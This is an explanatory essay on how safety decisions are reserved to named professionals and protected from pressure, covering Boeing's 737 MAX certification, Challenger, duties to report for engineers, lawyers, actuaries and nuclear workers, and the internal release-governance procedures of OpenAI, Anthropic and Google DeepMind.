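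In November 2016, at the height of work on certifying the 737 MAX, Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives, the people who acted for the FAA. A whistleblower later gave the survey to the House committee. In it, 39% said they perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. These are perceptions, and a deadline can make people feel pressured even if nobody has pressured them. But Boeing ran the survey itself, so there is no obvious reason to suspect exaggeration. Certifying an aircraft depends on a great many separate findings, so even a minority of representatives who felt pressured would have made many of them.

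### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX was an older airframe with larger engines, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose pointed steeply upward. Boeing compensated with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the nose down automatically. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing expanded the system's authority during development while making it depend on a single sensor. Faulty sensor data triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

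The House committee found that representatives had known things the FAA did not. According to the passage AirInsight quotes from its report, one representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016, including what would happen if the software activated repeatedly or acted on bad sensor data. The representative did not pass these concerns on to the FAA, and they led to no adequate change in the design.

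Reserving a decision for a professional works only if that person exercises the authority. This representative noticed the problem and told his colleagues, as a conscientious employee would, but as the FAA's representative he should also have told the FAA. The committee's account doesn't establish that anyone pressed him to keep quiet. He may have found it natural to settle an engineering question with engineers who shared his building and employer, and a ban on pressure wouldn't prevent that.

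Disclosure rules also mattered. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react to an unwanted activation within four seconds. In a simulator, one Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and considered the result catastrophic. Business Jet Traveler reports that Boeing did not have to share this with the FAA or airlines, though the committee called the decision to withhold it inexcusable.

When FAA specialists objected, their managers sometimes sided with Boeing. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) quotes the finding that FAA management overruled its technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". In one case, the specialists thought the MAX did not protect its rudder cables well enough from fragments of a broken engine. A unit member at Boeing considering a refusal could reasonably wonder whether the regulator would back her.

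Democratic staff wrote the report and had political reasons to be hard on the agency, but the FAA's own employees were nearly as critical. In an early 2020 survey of the FAA's safety staff, which the committee cites, 54% in the aircraft certification service thought the agency did not delegate certification work appropriately, and 56% thought outside influence on the agency was affecting safety.

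Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee took this as proof that the regulations were at fault. A unit member signs to confirm that a part or an aircraft meets a written standard. If the standard leaves out how long a frightened pilot takes to react, her finding will too, even if she is honest and independent.

### The law of 2020 and what the panel found

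The FAA alleged that the pressure continued after the crashes. In 2020 it proposed fines of $1.25 million, alleging that managers outside the unit had put undue pressure on members or interfered with them between September 2018 and May 2019, and again over the inspection of a 787 in February 2020. For nearly two years, employees in two units had also reported to managers who were not in approved positions. The agency said the members had still done their duty, so the legal separation evidently had some value even under pressure.

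Congress responded that December with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act made it unlawful for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with a unit member's work, and it made the supervisor personally subject to a fine. It also required the FAA to approve each new unit member, whereas Boeing had previously been able to choose them. The act defines interference as blatant or egregious behavior, such as harassment, berating or threats, or as assigning other duties that conflict with the delegated work. This covers a manager who shouts at an inspector, but probably not one who gives her a slightly smaller raise.

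The FAA expert panel required by the same act spent a year reviewing Boeing. It read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and seven surveys, and held over 250 interviews. Boeing had by then moved the unit away from the design engineers and the business divisions, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson whom the unit's members could consult. In its February 2024 report, the panel judged the new structure better but said it still allowed retaliation, "particularly with regards to salary and furlough ranking" (the order in which the company sends people home when work is short).

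Some members told the panel that their bosses had started treating them differently after they raised concerns, or had changed their assignments without asking. Others had not received a raise they expected, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*. These are interview reports, and an employee who misses a raise may be mistaken about why. The panel's other findings make the fear understandable all the same:

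- Some engineers in the unit hardly ever dealt with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, despite the change on paper.
- An engineer's company supervisor, who influenced her pay and career, also took part in the yearly audit of her work for the FAA.
- A manager could end up investigating a safety report that came from his own part of the company.
- Boeing had agreed some matters with FAA managers who overruled both unit members and the FAA's own oversight team without consulting them.

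The panel asked Boeing for figures showing whether its measures to protect the unit were working. Boeing had none, and the panel concluded that the company was not actively monitoring the measures. This suggests they were a low priority, because an aircraft manufacturer is good at measuring what it cares about. The product safety metric made up about 4% of executives' annual bonuses for 2022.

The FAA announced in *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) that it had accepted all 53 recommendations. A statement from a Senate hearing that April, published by Senator Cantwell's office, said that interference was still occurring, even though the act had put the FAA in charge of these employees.

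### Authority returned

The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for new 787s in 2022. These certificates confirm that a finished aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly. Boeing's unit kept other delegated work. View from the Wing reports that FAA officials tried to restore Boeing's authority to issue certificates in August 2023, and that an inspector general later found they had used no objective criteria and had relied on three inspections for the 787. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight, ending the attempt.

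In September 2025 the FAA (2025) proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, the legal maximum, for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one of them, the agency said, a Boeing employee pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX that the member had already found did not comply, so that the company could meet its delivery schedule (WBHM's *FAA seeks to fine Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations* quotes the agency's account). Boeing replied that it was reviewing the penalty and had since put a safety and quality plan in place. About two weeks later, at the end of the month, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some certificates, with the company and the agency alternating weeks.

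After eight months of this arrangement, the FAA (2026) announced that production quality had looked comparable whoever issued the certificates, and it returned the whole task of issuing them to Boeing from July 20, 2026. The agency still inspects and audits production. It had already renewed Boeing's wider authorization for three years in May 2025. The decision does not let Boeing approve new designs such as the MAX 7 on its own.

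Alternating weeks is a sensible experiment, much better than three inspections. It somewhat resembles the repeat measurements in the Gujarat audit study, but Boeing knew which weeks were its own and that the FAA would compare them, so its managers had good reason to leave the unit alone until July. The comparison is good evidence about the quality of the aircraft Boeing was building in those months, but weaker evidence about what will happen to a unit member who refuses an aircraft in a bad quarter, when no one else is taking alternate weeks.

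### One batch and one aircraft

Two hypothetical cases show where a company can put pressure on decisions reserved to named professionals. One involves 60,000 vials of an antibiotic, and the other involves a 737 that an airline expects on Friday.

| | The antibiotic | The 737 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Production and laboratory staff compile the batch record | Mechanics and quality inspectors complete the build record |
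| Doubt | Air pressure in the filling room dropped for nine minutes | A bracket does not match the approved drawing |
| Decision | The Qualified Person certifies the batch or refuses | A unit member finds that the aircraft complies or does not |
| While she decides | The vials stay in quarantine | The aircraft stays on the ground and the airline waits to pay |
| After a refusal | The company investigates further or destroys the vials | Boeing replaces the bracket, or disputes the finding with the FAA |
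| Next year's pay | The drug company decides | Boeing decides |

Pressure can affect the records before either woman sees them. If a technician records the nine minutes as three, the Qualified Person sees no reason to refuse. She can protect herself by visiting the filling room and asking for the raw data, which is roughly what ongoing assurance requires. The unit member likewise depends on a build record filled in by someone on the assembly line who faces the same Friday deadline.

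Once the doubt is on the record, managers who want it resolved usually make a reasonable argument. The plant manager asks the Qualified Person whether nine minutes matters when every sample has come back sterile. The question is fair and may have a reassuring answer, but a small sample can easily miss a handful of contaminated vials, so the process matters as well as the test. The Boeing manager points out that the bracket is stronger than the one in the drawing. If he is right, the drawing should be changed, but that will take longer than the Friday deadline allows.

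If the Qualified Person still refuses, the company has few options. A large manufacturer may employ several Qualified Persons and could quietly take the file to a more obliging one, but he would be signing for a batch that a colleague had refused, with the refusal recorded in her notes. Boeing, by contrast, can take a disagreement with a unit member to managers at the FAA. Such an appeal can be legitimate, because a unit member can be mistaken about a bracket. But the panel objected that some managers had decided these disputes without asking the unit member, or their own specialists, why she had refused.

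The last pressure comes months later, when each woman has a pay review with someone who remembers the delay, though nobody mentions the vials or the bracket.

### What makes a refusal hold

Much of a named professional's power comes from a default of "no", which means that work can't go ahead without her approval. The Qualified Person can stop a batch by doing nothing, so her employer has to persuade her, whereas the supermarket's data protection officer has to persuade the directors to stop. This matters most when the evidence is unclear, since doubtful cases go ahead under a default of "yes". But a default of "no" also makes it clear to managers whose mind they have to change, and members of the Boeing unit came under pressure even though the unit has that default on paper.

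Reserving a decision to a named professional can also harm patients, who may run short of an antibiotic because a cautious person withheld approval over a matter of nine minutes. The case for doing so is stronger where a wrong approval would be much worse than a delay and hard to reverse, as with a contaminated injection. An adviser backed by a regulator may be enough for the many uses of personal data that a company can quickly stop.

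Personal liability makes the default easier to keep, but it falls on the person with the least power. The American act of 2020 has the merit of also penalizing supervisors who interfere. Liability for signers alone may frighten good people away from the job, and the panel already worried that experienced unit members were leaving Boeing faster than it could replace them. It also rewards defensive habits, since a Qualified Person who fears suspension may learn to collect enough documents to show that a mistake was somebody else's.

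A regulator who inspects a company can look for information the company didn't send. Barkett and colleagues argue that decades of mostly successful collaboration between Boeing and the FAA had let trust replace independent checking. They conclude that authority to stop a release should lie outside the management chain under pressure to ship, and they apply this to AI companies too. This would help with the supervisors, but it would not have helped the FAA specialists, who already worked outside Boeing's management chain and whose own managers overruled them. A regulator's staff therefore need some of the same protection as the company's, including at least a written record of who overruled them and why.

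The hardest part is making a professional's career independent of the manager she refuses. Boeing's reorganization changed the unit's reporting lines, but managers could still influence its members' pay and furlough ranking. The panel recommended that Boeing and the FAA consider removing company supervisors from the yearly audit. That is worth doing, but a supervisor could still hold a refusal against her in other ways. Letting the unit set its members' pay, or having an outside body review every dismissal and demotion for a year or two after a refusal, would give her more protection. Either measure could also protect a poor engineer, much as the EU court feared with data protection officers.

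Being able to find work elsewhere can provide some of this protection without any rule about dismissal. Every authorized drug maker in the EU must have a Qualified Person, so one who falls out with her employer has a qualification that its competitors also need by law. But a member of Boeing's unit holds her authority through the unit and loses it if she resigns, and very few other companies build large airliners.

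## Duties to object and protection for those who do

Most experts inside companies have no veto. An engineer or a company lawyer can advise against a plan, and the managers can go ahead anyway. What the expert can do then falls into four steps:

1. She refuses to do or sign the work herself.
2. She reports up, taking the matter past her own manager, if necessary to the board.
3. She reports out, usually to a regulator.
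4. Afterward, she relies on the law to protect her from dismissal or other punishment, or to compensate her for it.

People often object within their organization but go no further. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) recall in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* that Volkswagen's software engineers objected to management about a program that cut a car's emissions only during official tests. The engineers did not tell the authorities, and the cars went on sale.

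Four sets of rules cover these steps unevenly. An important difference between them is whether the expert *must* do something or only *may*.

| | Refuse | Report up | Report out | Protection afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American engineers (association's code) | Must not sign plans that fall below standards | Must, if overruled and life or property is in danger | Must tell any "appropriate" authority | None in the code |
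| American securities lawyers | Not covered by the reporting rule | Must | May | May complain to the board about being dismissed |
| British pension actuaries | Not covered by the reporting duty | Not a required first step | Must, if the breach is significant | A report does not count as a breach of confidence |
| American nuclear workers | May, if the practice is unlawful and they have told the employer why | May | May | Reinstatement, back pay and damages |

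### Engineers who are overruled

In the United States, the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) covers the first three steps in its *Code of Ethics for Engineers*. If someone overrules an engineer's judgment in circumstances that endanger life or property, she must notify her employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate". A separate rule forbids her to complete, sign or seal plans that do not meet engineering standards. If the employer insists, she must notify the authorities and withdraw from the project.

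An engineer can invoke the rule on overruled judgments, but not the signature rule, when a plan is dangerous but meets every written standard. She then has to decide for herself whether the danger is real and which authority is appropriate, with no published standard to point to.

The code also requires engineers to keep an employer's information confidential. The society's ethics board has noted that one of the code's confidentiality clauses has no exception for danger. According to NSPE, the board responded by reading the code's other confidentiality rule together with the engineer's primary duty to protect the public. In another case, an engineer warned a town supervisor, who agreed to look into the matter and then did nothing. NSPE comments that there is "no black and white standard" for how far an engineer must go after that. This is honest, but it leaves the hardest part of the decision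 to an engineer who may already be in trouble at work.

A consulting engineer with twenty clients loses one of them if she withdraws from a project, but an employed engineer may have to resign. The code can't require her employer to keep her on, because the employer has not agreed to follow it.

### Lawyers who report up the ladder

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which changed who hires auditors, also required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to set minimum standards for lawyers who advise listed companies on securities matters. The resulting rule, Part 205 (SEC 2012), applies to both in-house and outside lawyers. Under the rule, the lawyer's client is the company, not the executives who instruct her.

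A company's lawyer who finds evidence of a serious violation must report it at once to the chief legal officer, or to both that officer and the chief executive. The chief legal officer must look into it and tell her the outcome. If she gets no appropriate response within a reasonable time, she must go to the board's audit committee, another committee of independent directors, or the whole board. She can skip the executives if she reasonably thinks they would ignore her. If she thinks the directors' response is also inadequate, her only remaining duty is to tell them why.

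She may then disclose confidential information to the SEC if she reasonably believes this is necessary to prevent a violation likely to cause investors or the company substantial financial harm. She may also do so to stop the company from lying to the SEC in an investigation, or to repair harm the company caused using her services.

The duty to report up has several gaps. It begins only when a prudent and competent lawyer could not reasonably avoid concluding that a violation was likely, so it does not cover questions on which competent lawyers would disagree. A junior lawyer satisfies the rule by telling her supervisor. The company can also respond by having another lawyer review the evidence, with the directors' consent. That lawyer's advice that he could put forward a "colorable defense", meaning one that is at least arguable, can count as an appropriate response even though it does not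 establish that the company obeyed the law.

A lawyer who breaks the SEC's Part 205 rule risks censure or a ban on practicing before the agency. Only the SEC can enforce the rule, so investors cannot sue her or the company for ignoring it. A lawyer who believes the company dismissed her for reporting may inform the board, but the rule doesn't require the board to act.

The SEC's original proposal, of November 2002, went further. An outside lawyer who reported a continuing or imminent violation likely to cause substantial harm, and got no adequate response, would have had to resign, tell the SEC that she had left for "professional considerations", and disown any filing she believed to be misleading. An in-house lawyer could have kept her job but would have had to disown the filing. Lawyers called this "noisy withdrawal", because the resignation would alert the regulator without explaining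 what was wrong.

Bar associations objected that executives would stop confiding in lawyers who might have to alert the government. The SEC left the requirement out of the final rule in January 2003 and asked for comments on an alternative, under which the company would have announced the lawyer's resignation, but it adopted neither version. The objection has some force, because lawyers cannot prevent misconduct if executives do not consult them. It is weaker for the most serious cases, in which the lawyer has already told the directors and they have done nothing, because confidentiality then mainly protects the people who ignored the warning.

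### Actuaries who must report out

British pension law gives actuaries the kind of outside reporting duty that American lawyers escaped. An actuary calculates how much money a pension fund needs today to pay pensions decades from now. The fund's members can't check the calculation, and they may learn of a shortfall only when they retire. After the publisher Robert Maxwell died in 1991, investigators found that he had taken hundreds of millions of pounds from his companies' pension funds. A 1995 act then required the actuaries and auditors of pension schemes to report breaches to a regulator.

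Section 70 of the Pensions Act 2004 extended the duty to trustees, employers and other advisers. They must report to the Pensions Regulator in writing if they have reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken a law relevant to running the scheme, and that the breach is likely to be of material significance to the regulator. The second condition means they need not report every minor breach, such as a late form. An actuary who fails to report without a reasonable excuse can be fined. Reporting does not breach her duty of confidentiality, though legal privilege still applies.

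Suppose an employer deducts pension contributions from wages and keeps the money for three months to pay suppliers. If the actuary has a right but no duty to report this, the finance director will know that reporting it was her choice. A duty lets her tell him that she has to report it and would face a penalty if she kept quiet. He may still dislike her report, but he can't reasonably treat it as disloyalty, and he has little to gain from replacing her with another actuary who has the same duty.

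A compulsory duty also has drawbacks. People who fear a penalty may report doubtful cases, which takes up the regulator's time and makes clients more guarded. The British rule works best when the breach is fairly definite, such as a missed payment. An actuary who merely thinks the trustees' investment policy is unwise has nothing to report under section 70, even if her reasons are good.

### Protection in the nuclear industry

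American nuclear law puts the main burden on the employer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's nuclear plants, forbids plant operators and their contractors to punish workers for raising possible violations (10 CFR 50.7; NRC, *Employee protection*, 2011). The rule covers any worker, professional or not, who takes such a concern to the employer or the NRC, or who testifies about it before Congress. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still included the section in July 2026.

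A worker may also refuse to take part in an unlawful practice if she has told the employer what is illegal about it. An engineer who thinks a lawful procedure is dangerous can report her concern, but the refusal clause doesn't clearly cover her if she declines to follow the procedure.

Punishment includes changes to pay and working conditions as well as dismissal. A worker who believes she has been punished has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the employer to reinstate her and pay damages. The NRC can fine the employer or suspend its license. It cannot compensate the worker, as its *Sanctions for Discrimination Against Employees Who Raise Safety Concerns* explains. The regulation also bans employment contracts and settlements that discourage workers from talking to the NRC.

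The employer may still discipline a worker for other reasons. As with the European data protection officers, the two sides then dispute which reason was the real one, and the worker may have been out of a job for months before anyone decides. But the threat to the employer's license is unusual. A plant that can't operate loses far more than a settlement would cost, so its lawyers have good reason to warn managers against retaliation.

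The available figures do not show how well this works. NRC's *Office of Investigations Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* counts 23 new investigations of alleged retaliation, up from 19 the year before and 10 in 2022. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* (2026), a briefing from a law firm that advises nuclear companies, puts the average for the four years before the pandemic at 40. The drop from that average could mean that managers retaliate less or that workers have become more reluctant to complain. Morgan Lewis also notes that, unlike in earlier years, the NRC did not report how many allegations its investigators had confirmed. Without that number, nobody outside the agency can tell the two explanations apart.

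### The night before the Challenger launch

Engineers had objected through the channels available to them before the space shuttle Challenger was lost. Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between each booster's segments to keep burning gas inside. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights. In January 1985, after the coldest launch up to then, they found soot beyond one of the seals, which meant that hot gas had leaked past it. That July, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, that a joint failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew.

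On January 27, 1986, forecasters expected a freezing night in Florida before the next morning's launch. In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch until the O-rings were at least 53°F (12°C), their temperature on a cold flight a year earlier. Lund presented the recommendation himself.

NASA's booster managers attacked the reasoning, pointing out that the engineers had little data from cold weather and that gas had also leaked on a warm day. One manager, Lawrence Mulloy, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Another, George Hardy, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

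Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk among themselves and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, made their case again with photographs and sketches and stopped when they saw they were not persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind. Four managers made the decision without asking the engineers for a vote and told NASA that Thiokol now recommended launching.

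NASA wanted the recommendation to launch in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, would not sign it, so a vice president in Utah signed and faxed it. McDonald went on arguing for a delay after the call ended. NASA's booster managers did not tell the officials who decided whether to launch that Thiokol's engineers had opposed it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven astronauts.

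McDonald's refusal had no effect because Thiokol could use another signature. The engineers had also taken their concerns to the vice president who had received Boisjoly's warning six months earlier, but they had no good way to report outside the company. NASA was the customer, and no separate regulator had authority over the launch. An engineer in Utah who wanted to reach NASA's top officials that night would have had to go around both his employer and the NASA managers it dealt with. No rule entitled him to do so, and no law clearly protected his job afterward.

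After McDonald and Boisjoly told the presidential commission investigating the accident what had happened, Thiokol took away much of their responsibility. Members of Congress protested, and the company put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint. Boisjoly went on leave and never returned to his job. Publicity after the seven deaths gave the two men what protection they had. If the launch had succeeded, they would probably have been remembered for trying to delay it for no reason.

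Protection for the engineers might not have changed the decision to launch Challenger. Barkett and colleagues draw on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the launch, which found that the managers sincerely believed it was safe. Each successful flight with a damaged O-ring had made the damage seem more acceptable. NASA had once required proof that a launch was safe, but by 1986 engineers had to prove that it was unsafe. A manager who thinks this way does not think he is suppressing a warning, so a law against retaliation would give him little reason to reconsider.

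The engineers could not prove their case either. They suspected cold stiffened the seals but could not say how likely a failure was, and the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. If any engineer with an unproven worry could have stopped a launch, the shuttle might seldom have flown. A more limited rule would have sent the disagreement to the officials making the decision. Barkett and colleagues recommend such a rule for AI companies. Staff would put safety objections in writing, managers would have to answer in writing, and the objection would go to someone outside the chain of command of those who want to proceed.

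The NRC has formal procedures of this sort for its own staff. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program*, employees can file a "nonconcurrence" while a position is still under review, and a separate process handles other differing professional opinions. Neither gives the objector a veto, but a similar procedure would at least have put Thiokol's original recommendation in front of the people who approved the launch.

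### Testing a code of ethics

Whether a written duty makes people more likely to object is a separate question. McNamara and colleagues tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computing professionals, on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined that they were the new lead developer at a company. In each of 11 situations, they chose one of two actions or answered "unsure". About half read that the company's culture rested on the ACM code and saw a short version of it. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

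The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. In the situation that resembled the Volkswagen case, the published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code were willing to write software that cheats a test, as were 21 of the 56 who did not see it.

The experiment was a fairly weak test of professional ethics. Participants saw the code once, in an online questionnaire, and nobody could punish them for ignoring it. The comparison group had also read about strong ethical standards, which may have influenced their answers, and the groups were too small to reveal a modest effect. McNamara and colleagues cite several studies in other fields in which people made fewer unethical choices when a code was present, and others that found no effect. Still, the result counts against the hope that publishing a code alone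 will change what developers do.

Knowing about a real case may have more effect. None of the nineteen students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterward had agreed to write the cheating software, while some of the other students had. This is only suggestive, because students who follow the news may differ in other ways. They may also have refused because the scandal taught them that people get caught, rather than for ethical reasons.

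### Who exposes fraud and what it costs them

For *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) collected 216 cases of alleged fraud between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They read about 800 news items per case to identify who first brought each fraud to light. Employees did so in 17% of the cases, auditors in 10% and the SEC in 7%. Employees can learn about a fraud by doing their jobs, without having to go looking for it as an outside investigator does.

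Employees stayed anonymous in 45% of the cases they exposed. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee alleged being fired, pushed into resigning, or given significantly different responsibilities as a result of coming forward. Many said, "If I had to do it over again, I wouldn't". These are the employees' own claims, and some may have had other problems at work. But people who expected the worst treatment may have kept quiet, which would leave them out of the figures.

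The study is less informative about objections inside a company. It includes only frauds that became public, so it leaves out any employee who persuaded her boss to stop. For Enron, it credits a regional edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive the press called the whistleblower, because the newspaper's reporting first began to expose the fraud.

Money seems to have encouraged employees more than legal protection did. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers, and successful claimants in Dyck and colleagues' sample collected an average of $46.7 million. These rewards are more likely in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% of those in other industries. The researchers found no evidence that the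 employee protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had any effect, though their data covered only about two years after it passed. Rewards under the False Claims Act also require money to recover, so the Thiokol engineers, who objected before the accident, could not have claimed one.

Auditors responded differently. Those who exposed a client's fraud were more likely to lose the client than those who didn't, and did not clearly gain other business. Yet after a professional standard of October 2002 gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud, the share of cases they exposed rose from 6% to 24%. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had just collapsed and regulators were watching the whole profession, so the new standard may not explain the whole increase. The increase is still evidence against the view that duties never affect what experts do. Auditors risk losing their licenses and facing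 lawsuits, while the developers in the ACM experiment faced no penalty for ignoring the code.

### What a license adds to a refusal

Like the Qualified Person who certifies medicines, any licensed expert has something to lose by obeying a bad order. If a developer orders a structural engineer to approve beams that are too thin, she can reply that her state's licensing board could end her career for it. This gives her a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on the developer respecting her conscience.

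The strength of this argument depends on the chance of punishment. Suppose refusing to sign would cost her a promotion worth $40,000, and losing her license would cost her $1 million in future income. If she cares only about money, she should refuse when the chance of losing her license for signing is above 4%. At 1%, the expected loss from signing is $10,000, so she signs. The developer can make the same estimate, so a threat that licensing boards never carry out gives her no bargaining power.

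The argument also fails when the employer doesn't need a license holder. Thiokol's managers could recommend a launch without a licensed engineer, and most American states exempt at least some engineers who work for manufacturers from licensing. Software developers are in a similar position, because the ACM can expel members but can't stop them from writing software. Of the 105 professionals in the experiment, only 39 were familiar with the ACM and knew that it had a code of ethics.

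### Why colleagues seldom punish

Self-regulating professions have often been reluctant to punish their members, as Freidson found among doctors in the 1960s. Later evidence is somewhat better but not reassuring. In a survey of 1,891 American physicians published in *JAMA* (DesRoches et al., 2010), about 17% knew directly of an incompetent colleague in their own hospital or practice, and a third of those physicians had not reported the colleague. Some thought somebody else was dealing with it, and others thought nothing would happen if they reported it.

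Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants stricter discipline, reported in 2011 on 10,672 American doctors whose hospitals had restricted or revoked their right to practice there. State medical boards had taken no action against 55% of them. The boards were probably missing serious cases, because hospitals restrict doctors only after judging their work quite harshly, though some of these doctors may not have deserved to lose a license over a local dispute.

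A profession's rules can also serve its members' financial interests. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned competitive bidding in its code and defended the ban as a way to prevent cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected that defense in 1978, and the society had to remove the ban. A rule against undercutting colleagues' prices raises every member's income, so an association might well enforce it more eagerly than a rule against obeying bad orders, which protects the public but may cost members their clients.

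All this evidence concerns incompetence or prices. Punishing someone for obeying a bad order is probably even harder, because the employer who gave the order won't complain. Colleagues who know about it may have obeyed similar orders themselves, and the patient or tenant may never find out.

Regulators can impose some of the punishment that colleagues don't. Morgan Lewis describes two employees of a nuclear contractor who pleaded guilty to falsifying calibration records for test equipment. The NRC banned one from licensed nuclear work for five years and the other for two. But a false record is much easier to prove than a bad judgment. To punish Lund for changing his recommendation, someone would have had to decide whether a competent engineer could honestly have done the same, and only other engineers could have judged that well.

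## Who decides on safety inside AI companies

No American or European law requires a qualified person to sign off before a company trains a powerful AI system further, uses it internally or releases it. AI developers have written their own procedures for judging whether these steps are safe, and their own employees carry out those procedures.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the leading developers, publish safety procedures that begin in much the same way. Staff test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as guiding a novice through making a known biological weapon. If the model reaches a set threshold, the company has to add safeguards. The procedures differ in what happens when the people who assessed the model think its release should be delayed.

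### OpenAI's advisers

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff write a report on what a new model can do. If the model needs safeguards, they write a second report on how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or conclude that the safeguards are too weak and propose better ones.

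The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides. He may accept a risk that the group considers too high, and he may decide without its participation, since it does not have "the ability to 'filibuster'". The company's leadership also picks the group's chair, who has the final say within the group, and appoints its members for one-year terms, so executives who dislike a member's advice can wait for her term to end.

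The board has more power than the advisers. In 2024 OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into an independent board committee under Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning. Company leaders brief the committee on the safety tests of major models. It now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee can review the executives' decisions, and the board can reverse them.

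The committee's members also have some protection from commercial pressure. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI, the company's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require its directors to consider only its mission when making safety and security decisions. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, founded a research nonprofit and later worked on AI safety for the American government, so his reputation doesn't depend on the company.

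But a release can go ahead without the committee's approval. To stop one, the committee's members have to learn of the problem and act in time, and they rely largely on the executives whose decision they are reviewing to tell them about it.

OpenAI has been revising these arrangements. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, bars the release of a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, but leaves decision rights as they were in 2025. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The *Financial Times* reported that month that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI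 preparedness team*.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of November 18, 2026, describes a process that is stricter in one respect. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before outside customers get it. But the post also says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas under the 2025 framework, every covered release went to the group. This could be loose wording in a blog post, or it could mean the group now sees fewer decisions.

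### Anthropic's officer and trustees

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has gone through eight versions since 2023. The May 2025 version committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, who decided jointly with the chief executive whether a model had reached a threshold and whether the company could release it. OpenAI's advisers, by contrast, do not share in making such decisions.

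In 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A founder is hard to intimidate and Kaplan knows the models well, but he also owns part of the company. Rules against dismissal would not remove that financial interest. His position was similar to that of a drug company owner who acts as his own Qualified Person.

Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. When Anthropic described it in 2023, the Trust had five trustees and was due to elect a majority of the company's board within four years. This gives outsiders an unusual say in who supervises the executives. But the original terms let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

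The Trust gained some powers in 2026. According to Anthropic's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), since April the trustees can request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. They also approve the choice of reviewer and receive regular briefings. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, says that the Trust and the board must both approve any decision to go ahead that rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger Anthropic adds to what other developers already cause.

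The company's own staff still prepare the assessments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the review a model goes through before employees use it. It also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Claude is Anthropic's own model, so its review may catch mistakes but is hardly an outside opinion.

### Google DeepMind's forum

At Google DeepMind, a committee called the Launch Review forum approves the release of new models, according to Google (2026). The company's safety framework requires an internal body to approve a safety case before a model's broad release, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policies. A safety case is a documented argument that the risk is acceptable.

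Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes a Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by the chief operating officer, which evaluates projects and advises the teams working on them. It also describes a council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Another council brings together senior Google managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet.

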